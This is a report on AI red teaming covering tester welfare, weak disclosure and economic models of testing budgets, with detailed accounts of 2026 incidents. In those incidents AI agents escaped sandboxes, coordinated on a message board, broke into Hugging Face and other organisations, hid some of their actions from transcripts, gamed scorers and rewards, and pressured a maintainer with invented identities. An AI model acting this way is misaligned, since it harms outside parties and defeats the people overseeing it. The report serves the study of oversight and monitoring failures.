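The most direct measurement comes from earlier research cited in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Members of a stereotyped group rated conversations containing the stereotypes as more harmful than outsiders did. Because both groups rated the same conversations, the difference came from the raters.

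A higher rating is not necessarily more accurate. But part of the harm of offensive content is the reaction of the people it describes, so a company that wants to predict that reaction has good reason to ask them. The same argument would not apply to a dangerous chemistry answer, where the concern is whether the instructions work.

Kim and colleagues asked 20 South Koreans to look for a stereotype that had been used against them. All had attended universities outside the Seoul area, and many employers regard graduates of those universities as inferior. Outsiders may miss this prejudice because a university place looks like a fair measure of effort, even though family income and location affect who gets one. The researchers found that participants used their experience of discrimination to devise strategies for exposing the bias. But every participant belonged to the stereotyped group, so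 the study can't show how much less outsiders would have found.

Kim and colleagues cite a project in which clinicians joined a red team for healthcare AI and identified critical risks that the technical team had missed. This is some evidence that clinicians help, but it doesn't show whether the technical team could have found those risks with a good medical checklist. None of these studies measures how much a lawyer or an expert in local politics adds.

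Technical knowledge matters less for some red teaming. Inie and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people from different backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models. People with no specialist training could jailbreak them, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more. A doctor can therefore probably learn to attack a model, as Anthropic's biosecurity experts did, and teaching medicine to an experienced jailbreaker may be harder.

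Opening red teaming to the public brings in people from more backgrounds but gives each person little time to test. In 2023 the hacker convention DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. According to Feffer and colleagues, people recruited at live events could complete only one task each, and tasks in crowdsourced exercises took about 30 to 50 minutes. Two of the expert campaigns they examined lasted six or seven months.

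Feffer and colleagues found that crowds working under such limits concentrated on risks where they could succeed easily, so harder ones could go untested. The number of people at an event like DEF CON is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly they tested the models.

Public red-teaming events may still be worthwhile for other reasons. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three such events. They conclude that the events teach people how AI systems fail, but object that the public tests systems companies have already built and has little say in what companies build. A developer could gain publicity from an event without learning much about its product.

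### What the work costs testers

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged that red teaming can harm testers psychologically. Like content moderators, red teamers repeatedly see disturbing material, but they also have to produce it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) gives the example of a tester who must study a hate group to imitate it.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that playing the attacker adds its own risk. They cite earlier reports of guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red teamers. *AURA* (2024), which examined several jobs that involve harmful content, also found that the adversarial side of red teaming added to "moral injury", the distress of taking part in something that violates one's beliefs.

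Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to explain how attacking a machine could harm the person doing it. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner and showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when they communicated only by text. The experiment makes lasting harm to red teamers more believable, but it can't show how common that harm is.

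Anthropic's results were more reassuring. The people who reviewed other testers' conversations rated their feelings from 0 to 4, averaging 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for afraid and 1.73 for attentive. However, these averages come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, with no comparison group, and anyone who found the work unbearable could have left without answering.

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study reported stress and more negative thoughts about their own group, but also a greater sense of agency from protecting others. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed possible symptoms of trauma, so a company that recruits without such screening might see worse effects.

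| Protection | Who used or proposed it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, and freedom to choose topics | Ganguli and colleagues, for attackers | No separate test |
| Hourly pay, a group chat, and previews that let people skip a conversation | Ganguli and colleagues, for reviewers | Low distress in a small survey, with no comparison group |
| Advance warning, and screening for trauma symptoms | Kim and colleagues | Measures before and after one session, but no unprotected group |
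| Practices borrowed from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators | Pendse and colleagues | Argument by analogy |

None of the studies in the table compared testers who had a particular protection with testers who didn't. A company could easily run some of these comparisons, for example by randomly giving half its reviewers the preview feature and checking whether they reported less distress and whether they missed more harmful conversations. Withholding counselling from a control group would be harder to justify.

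Pay and contracts affect welfare too. Ganguli and colleagues had heard from specialists in online safety that quotas add stress, and they paid reviewers at least $20 an hour. But they paid their Mechanical Turk attackers by the set, which came to about $15 an hour or more. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of 2 to 2.5 hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. These rates are far below what a medical or security specialist would charge.

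Pendse and colleagues also warn that many red teamers are not full-time employees of the company whose model they test, so they may lack health benefits to cover treatment. Confidentiality rules can make this worse by stopping them from talking about a distressing day. A contractor's low hourly rate may leave out costs that the contractor bears.

### "Security theater" and narrow testing

Even skilled, well-treated testers can't make a product safer if the company ignores their findings. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises from 2023 or earlier. All of them uncovered harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The public accounts often made it hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems, and none gave the full cost of the exercise.

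They argue from this that presenting red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater". But they accept that red teaming finds real flaws, and that companies may do more in private than they disclose. Releasing a model after finding flaws doesn't prove that the testing was for show, since the developer may have fixed them. However, outsiders often can't tell a serious campaign from a token one.

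Better reporting would resolve part of this. Feffer and colleagues list questions for a team to settle before, during and after a campaign, such as how much risk is acceptable, what resources the testers have and who is responsible for fixing what they find. For the imaginary e-mail assistant, a customer would learn almost nothing from "experts tested it for three weeks". A useful report would give the version, the threat model, the hours worked, the serious flaws, which of them could still be exploited after the fix, and which risks nobody had tested.

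Clear reporting doesn't help if the scope is too narrow. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question a project at seven stages, from conception to retirement, and to begin by asking whether it needs AI at all. A red team that receives the finished e-mail assistant may find dozens of ways to make it send a harmful reply. Someone who questioned the design earlier might have insisted that the customer approve every message, which would have blocked many of those attacks. Majumdar and colleagues have not tested their framework, and they concede that methods from conventional security may not transfer fully to AI.

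They also recommend a shared system for reporting flaws, because an attack on one model may work on others. This would probably improve security across the industry, but it would weaken the competitive case, since a company that paid to find a flaw would share it with its rivals. Companies may also keep quiet because red-team data can embarrass them, as Ganguli and colleagues note.

Good reporting also doesn't settle who can act on the results. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to launch the product, and that outsiders may be more willing to recommend it but usually lack the power to block the release. They suggest combining internal and external testers, and disclosing what the testers recommended and what the company did in response.

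## Incidents of 2026 and what testing had to do with them

In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations during safety tests, which made it a pressing question whether companies act on warnings. The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks other software so that its developer can learn how well it can hack. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sealed computing environment, called a sandbox, to contain the attacks.

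These incidents are evidence about using human judgement to supervise an automated test while it runs. They are little help in deciding whether people write better attacks than software, because software did the attacking in all of them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw. Agents running on both models got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

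The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, except the day Hugging Face cut off the agents, which comes from the blogger Dubach.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet against the rules and left each other messages on an internal service | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of that service | On-call staff investigated an alert, traced it to an evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
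| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Responders took it offline, blocked the flaw they had found and let evaluations resume |
| 8–9 July | Got out again through a different flaw | OpenAI reports no response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
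| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI investigated an alert and connected its agents to the breach |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to realise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face noticed the breach sooner. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026), Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement.

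On-call staff could have stopped the June run, but they looked at it and let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring helps only with the signs that staff missed, so the company also needs a clearer rule about when to stop a run after staff see a sign.

However, stopping that one run might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI shut the service down on 5 July, and agents found another way out within days of the evaluations resuming. The responders had dealt with a software flaw, but the larger problem was that agents were pooling what they learned. On-call staff had already connected the June activity to an improvised message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still not aware of the board or its significance.

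Removing the ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved before the test began might also have prevented trouble. OpenAI's testing had found 198 of them, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. However, a task that no model has solved may only be very hard, and hard tasks are the ones that show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

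### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and over 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 agents joined the attack.

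Nobody could have supervised the agents by reading their messages as they were posted. The agents filled the board in five days, and one person spending ten seconds on each message would need more than 190 hours to read it. Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At this scale, a human supervisor depends on software to pick out what deserves attention.

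OpenAI had software that might have done so. In preliminary experiments, it later tested the automatic reviewer from its commercial coding product on some of the runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability. That justified turning off filters that block hacking, but a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent leaves the sandbox would not have interfered with the measurement.

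The two reports differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they attacked to find solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues think they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never set up such a check.

They also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different runs or logs. If they don't, a supervisor who relied on those transcripts could have been misled.

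The investigators did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded, because the agreed scope excluded it. The right-hand column of the table, which matters most for judging human supervision, is therefore based mostly on OpenAI's own account.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The earliest incident happened in April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

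The models in these incidents did not have to break out of a sandbox, because Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. It blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection. A person who tested the connection before the first run could have prevented all three incidents.

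A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR. The first search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours with no human turns, so people had plenty of time to step in. But Anthropic generally checked evaluations afterwards, using automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find something as rare as the first three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about 47%. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review 39% of the runs, even if the automated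 review flagged every break-in in the sample.

An alert sent after an action might also come too late. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only to selected partners, published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. A supervisor who took two hours to respond to an alert would have been too late to stop this. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. Anthropic says its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it tested them on cases it already knew about.

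### When people misread the evidence

Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, partly because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. In September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims based on the models' statements. By then they had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

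People eventually did better than the monitor because they thought to change the evidence and watch what the model did. This took weeks, but an on-call supervisor has to decide in minutes.

Human reviewers can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Automated monitors flagged some environments as faulty, but reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's June decision was a similar failure, since software issued a warning and people judged that the run could continue.

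Anthropic now asks its outside testers to let the model try to escape the sandbox before an evaluation begins, under close human supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to confirm that every task is solvable and to state what is off limits. During the run, a monitor should alert a person and end the exercise if the model oversteps. Most of the human work comes before the test starts, when people have time to think.

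### The British government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in July. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI later found 19 unsanctioned actions involving real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs it examined. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

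CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI contained the incident within about an hour. That is far quicker than either company managed, but the hour probably starts from when staff noticed the incident. The technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and states that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

In the most detailed case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI and Anthropic jointly reviewed the incident in October to find out whether it was a fluke. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

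AISI had not expected anything this severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic had seen no warning in its pre-release audits either. Anthropic admits that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and that mixed signs it was simulated with signs it was real. It has since added one.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That rate is still high, though Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts what a model would do on the real internet.

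### Tests that stopped something

Testing also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, a failure similar to that of the agents in July.

None of the six earlier red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined led a developer to withhold a model, so OpenAI's decision to withhold this one is an exception. It isn't clear from the news report whether people or software designed the tests, or which of them first noticed the problem. People decided to withhold the model, but that would be true even if software had run every test. The Hugging Face breach had also given OpenAI a strong reason to take the result seriously, so the same result a year earlier might not have stopped the release.

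Anthropic reports two less dramatic cases. In February it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught the model to do this. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 faulty environments, and in simulations that model escaped its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree.

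That experiment is some of the best evidence that checking prevents harm, because it shows what can happen without the checks. But Anthropic concentrated the faulty tasks on purpose, so the experiment can't show how much harm the ordinary level of checking prevented.

### What the incidents cost

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and began rebuilding the affected systems. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also brought in lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. Wijk and colleagues' investigation put three people on OpenAI's premises for six days. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The same amount would pay for 40 teams to test a product at $10,000 a team.

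Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some remained suspended at the end of August.

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because its security team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The effort began in early April, before the company knew of any of these incidents, so it should not be counted as one of their costs. Product teams also paused most new features, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year and the average move lasted three months, the engineers' time alone came to about $15 million.

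This was preventive spending, and it suggests that heavy investment does not reliably bring security. Anthropic writes that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially outside evaluations. Checking the internet connection in Irregular's test environment would have cost almost nothing by comparison.

The incidents also brought political scrutiny. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office complained that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic began looking only after a competitor's disclosure.

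### What stays out of the record

Incident records can't show how often testing succeeds, because a flaw that engineers fix in time causes no incident.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic had none to report until it searched. It then found three, and a wider search brought the total to four. METR (2026) announced in August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. A developer with no reported incidents may have run safer tests, or may not have searched. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. According to The Decoder, METR has since documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, so the problem extends beyond two companies. Calculating a rate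 would also require a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Developers also control much of what outsiders may publish. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the Hugging Face investigation, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it made no redactions.

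Access improved in the autumn. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes an agreement that gives six METR employees access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the pace of research and not the break-ins, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

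Public databases can also distort the record by preserving a company's first explanation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry dated 1 September and marked as AI-generated, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. Eight days later, Anthropic published its revised account, which puts much more of the blame on the models' behaviour.

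## Economic models of how much testing is worth

Incident reports show what some failures cost, but a company setting a red-teaming budget has to weigh the cost of testing against losses that may never happen. Economists already had a way to do this for computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Their reasoning applies to red teaming if engineers fix what the testers find.

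### The best amount to spend

The firm chooses its spending, z, to make this as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) is the chance that remains after it spends z. The bracket is therefore the reduction in risk that the money buys. L is the size of the loss, which turns that reduction into dollars, and subtracting z leaves the net gain. (Gordon and Loeb also multiply the loss by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The example below assumes that somebody will.)

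These models assume that each extra dollar spent on testing lowers the risk, but by less than the dollar before. The firm should then keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose the imaginary e-mail assistant has a 40% chance of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected loss is $4 million. One of the simplest forms for the remaining chance is

S = v / (1 + αz)

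where α measures how much good a dollar of testing does. If α is 0.000005 per dollar, spending $200,000 halves the chance of a loss, because αz is then 1. The last dollar prevents one dollar of loss when vαL / (1 + αz)² = 1, which gives

z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

In this example vαL is 20 and its square root is about 4.47, so the best amount to spend is (4.47 − 1) / 0.000005, or about $694,000. That is 17% of the expected loss.

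| Spending on testing | Chance of a loss | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| $200,000 | 20% | $2,000,000 | $2,200,000 |
| $694,000 | 9% | $895,000 | $1,589,000 |
| $2,000,000 | 3.6% | $364,000 | $2,364,000 |
| $3,800,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $4,000,000 |

The product gets safer with each row of the table, but the company's total cost starts to rise again once it spends more than $694,000 on testing. If it spends more than $3.8 million, it does worse than if it had never tested. The model therefore supports spending only up to a point, contrary to VentureBeat's advice to go "all-in".

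The right amount to spend on testing can also be zero. The first dollar prevents vαL dollars of expected loss, which is $20 here. If α were 0.00000025 or less, the first dollar would prevent at most one dollar of loss, and the company should spend nothing. With this form of S, testing is worth starting only if halving the risk costs less than the expected loss without testing.

| Spending that halves the risk | α per dollar | Best spending | Chance of a loss that remains |
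|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000,000 | 0.00000025 | $0 | 40% |
| $2,000,000 | 0.0000005 | $828,000 | 28% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.000001 | $1,000,000 | 20% |
| $200,000 | 0.000005 | $694,000 | 9% |
| $20,000 | 0.00005 | $263,000 | 3% |

Once testing is fairly effective, further improvement lets a company get most of the benefit for less money. If automated attackers make testing ten times as productive, for example, the company may do best to spend less on it.

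No company knows its α, but testing too little can cost far more than testing too much. Suppose this company spends $694,000 because it thinks $200,000 halves the risk, when halving it really takes $4 million. It loses about $100,000. If it instead thinks halving the risk takes $4 million, when it really takes $200,000, it spends nothing and gives up a net gain of $2.4 million. This is a good argument for doing some testing under uncertainty, but not a great deal.

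*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models companies that deploy AI, with a similar threshold for spending on defence. In the model, the optimal spending on AI-specific defence is zero until the AI's capability multiplied by the loss from a breach passes a certain level. Above that level, a company that upgrades to a more capable AI needs more defence for each unit it deploys, and it bears this cost before the upgrade makes it more productive.

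### The 37% limit and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb proved that for two families of S, the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. For the form used above, the ceiling is 25%. The 1/e limit is easiest to derive when every dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage, so that S = v·e^(−kz). The best spending is then ln(kvL)/k. Dividing by the expected loss vL gives ln(kvL)/(kvL), and ln(x)/x is at most 1/e.

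*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extended the limit to any S that falls by a constant or shrinking percentage with each extra dollar. This covers a company that chooses among independent protections and buys the best value first. For example, if one filter stops half of all attacks and an unrelated filter stops half of the rest, a quarter of attacks get through.

Protections don't always combine like that. If an attacker can reach the e-mail assistant by three routes and will use whichever is open, closing two of them may achieve very little until the third is closed too. Economists have found several such exceptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits Hausken with the first counterexamples, which dropped the assumption that each dollar spent on security achieves less than the one before.

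Willemson then found counterexamples that keep this assumption. In his basic example, spending b removes the threat completely, and after spending a smaller amount z, the remaining chance is v(1 − z/b)^k. If b is $4 million and k is just above 2, the e-mail company's best spending is about $2 million, half its expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition lets k fall towards 1. Each dollar is then almost as useful as the one before it until the threat is gone, and the best spending can approach the whole expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on applying the model, accepts that the 37% rule does not always hold.

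These exceptions may matter more for redesigning a product than for testing it. A company can remove a threat for good by taking away the assistant's ability to send email, but red teaming seldom removes every way of attacking a feature that stays in the product.

Setup costs are a more ordinary reason to go over 37%. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security staff and pays no new fixed costs. If the e-mail company first had to spend $1 million on recruiting testers and building tools, its best total spending would be about $1.69 million, or 42% of the expected loss. Testing would still be worthwhile, because it saves $2.4 million before the setup cost, but it would not be if setup cost $3 million.

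High risk doesn't always justify high spending. In the second type of breach-probability function that Gordon and Loeb consider, very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. In one example with $400,000 at stake, extra spending pays only if the initial chance of a successful attack is between roughly 10% and 70%. A company whose product fails against nearly every attack might do better to redesign it than to commission another red-teaming campaign.

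Their model also leaves out catastrophes. They assume that the firm cares only about average gains and losses, which they say becomes unrealistic if a loss is large enough. A developer worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon should not set its testing budget by taking 17% of a guessed figure.

### Attackers who respond to spending

Gordon and Loeb treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but a criminal may look for an easier target when a company improves its defences. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, model an attacker who makes this choice. They find that the older model's spending levels are generally too low, and that a company may rationally spend up to the whole potential loss. A small change in the system's initial vulnerability can also move the best decision from "all in" to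 "none". Their model is the strongest theoretical support for heavy spending, but it depends on attackers noticing the defence and reacting to it.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply the idea to AI red teaming. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. Here, the company decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing the system after a break-in, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up if

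discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (value of access × search productivity) / cost of searching

A company can therefore deter attackers by finding flaws sooner, recovering faster, or both. Fast recovery deters them because a break-in that lasts only an hour is worth less to them.

When attacks are very cheap, deterrence may cost too much. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, the best plan is then to buy no extra testing and spend only on faster repair. The company's combined spending and losses come to 4.10 in arbitrary units, compared with 6.57 if it can buy only testing. The numbers were chosen for illustration, so a real company can't use them to divide its budget. But OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company that slow might well gain more from better incident response than from another red team.

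### Dividing the money between people and software

A company should divide its testing budget between people and software so that the last dollar spent on each prevents the same amount of damage. Suppose another $100,000 would prevent $150,000 of damage if spent on automated testing and $400,000 if spent on specialists' time. The company should move money to the specialists. As it does so, the specialists use up their best ideas and the company cuts only the least productive automated runs, so the two figures move closer together. If the company has no fixed budget, it should stop adding money when another $100,000 spent on either would prevent only $100,000 of damage.

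Average cost per flaw is easier to calculate than the cost of finding more flaws, but it can be misleading. A program that found 1,000 flaws for its first $100,000 has an average cost of $100 per flaw. If the next $100,000 would find only ten more, at $10,000 each, that money may be better spent on human testers.

Whether human testers are worth paying for can also depend on how much their findings overlap with the software's. If a product has 100 equally serious flaws, and software finds 80 while people working separately find 40, the people may have found anywhere from none to all of the 20 flaws that the software missed.

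If each flaw would cause $50,000 of damage on average and the human campaign costs $300,000, the campaign breaks even by catching six of those 20. Testers who find flaws independently of the software would catch about eight. Testers who look for the same obvious weaknesses as the software might catch two, and the campaign would lose $200,000. Hiring better testers who find 60 flaws would not help if the software had already found the extra 20.

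Majumdar and Chavan's spending model leaves out overlap between the findings of human and automated testing. It adds the two into a single rate of discovery, which implies that a company should pay only for the one that costs less per discovery, unless they cost exactly the same. This result follows from treating the two kinds of finding as interchangeable, which is the point in dispute.

Another part of their paper treats the question better, by giving each method its own chance of finding each flaw and having the company use one method per round. Suppose software has no chance of finding a certain flaw, while a human team works one round in ten and has a 5% chance of finding it in each round it works. The average chance of discovery is then 0.5% per round, and after 500 rounds there is about a 92% chance that the team has found the flaw. Majumdar and Chavan also warn that a company running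 several methods at once can't add their chances of discovery, because the methods may report the same flaw.

### Why buyers may not reward good testing

In Gordon and Loeb's model, L, the loss from a breach, can include the sales a company loses afterward. The competitive case for testing also requires that testing win customers from rivals when nothing has gone wrong.

Customers can't easily reward security they can't see. George Akerlof explained the problem in 1970 with the market for used cars, where sellers know more than buyers, and Ross Anderson applied the argument to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Suppose a carefully tested assistant costs $115 a year to supply and is worth $130 to a customer, while a careless one costs $80 and is worth $90. If customers can't tell them apart and half the products are careful, they will pay the average value, $110.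 The careful company loses $5 on every sale and leaves the market. Customers then pay $90 for the careless product, even though many would have paid $130 for the careful one.

Outside testing could solve this if it gave customers a credible signal, one that a careless company would not find worthwhile to imitate. Say a test costs $100,000, each company has 10,000 customers, and a pass raises the price from $90 to $130. A careless company that passed would take in an extra $400,000, so it will skip the test only if its chance of passing is below 25%. If the test is easy, every company will take it, and customers will learn nothing from a pass.

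The size of a red-teaming budget is a poor signal of how careful a company is, because a careless one can spend just as much on testing with a narrow scope and a weak threat model. Customers learn more from outside testers who are free to publish bad results, and from tests whose scope the developer did not choose.

A credible signal, such as passing a test, stops being an advantage once every developer has it. No developer can then charge extra for passing, and most of the benefit goes to customers because of competition. Testing may still be worth paying for as a cost of staying in the market, since a company that stopped would lose business.

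### What happens when rivals also invest

Tsoy (2026) models this kind of competition in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. A developer supplies one language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in customer-service chatbots. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety data, which may come from red teaming. Accidents cost the agencies money, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others.

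This competitive incentive doesn't require customers to observe security. But the agencies all have the same incentive, so they all invest and nobody gains market share. Under Tsoy's formulas, if five agencies offer fairly close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and returns to safety data are like those in the worked example, each agency aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's joint profit. Customers benefit because lower costs mean lower prices. Once Tsoy counts their gains, the best level in this example is slightly higher than the one the agencies aim for.

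The developer has the opposite problem. Suppose it could spend $6 million on testing that would save each of ten agencies $1 million. The agencies would save $10 million in total, but if the developer can recover only half of that through higher fees, it loses $1 million and won't do the testing. In Tsoy's model, the developer may underinvest for this reason, and bargaining over fees doesn't naturally fix the problem. The model assumes that the agencies are all alike and excludes catastrophic risks, so it fits everyday chatbot errors better than the incidents of July.

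Testing can also help people who don't pay for it. Lelarge shows that firms on a shared network invest too little in security because each firm's protection also benefits the others. In some cases, a firm's incentive to invest falls as more of the others invest. AI developers that share the flaws they find are in a similar position, and each may be tempted to wait for another to pay for the testing.

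If a failure of the e-mail assistant would also cost outsiders $10 million, the best spending for society as a whole would be about $1.06 million, compared with $694,000 for the company alone. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), Gordon and colleagues later found that harm to others raises the best spending by at most 37% of that expected harm.

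### The price of delay

Testing can also delay a launch. The best testing plan for the e-mail assistant produces a net gain of $2.4 million, but a four-week delay would wipe that out if each week cost about $600,000 in lost profit. A smaller or faster campaign might still produce a net gain. The cost of delay therefore strengthens the case for software that can test overnight, and for human testing that starts early enough to run alongside development.

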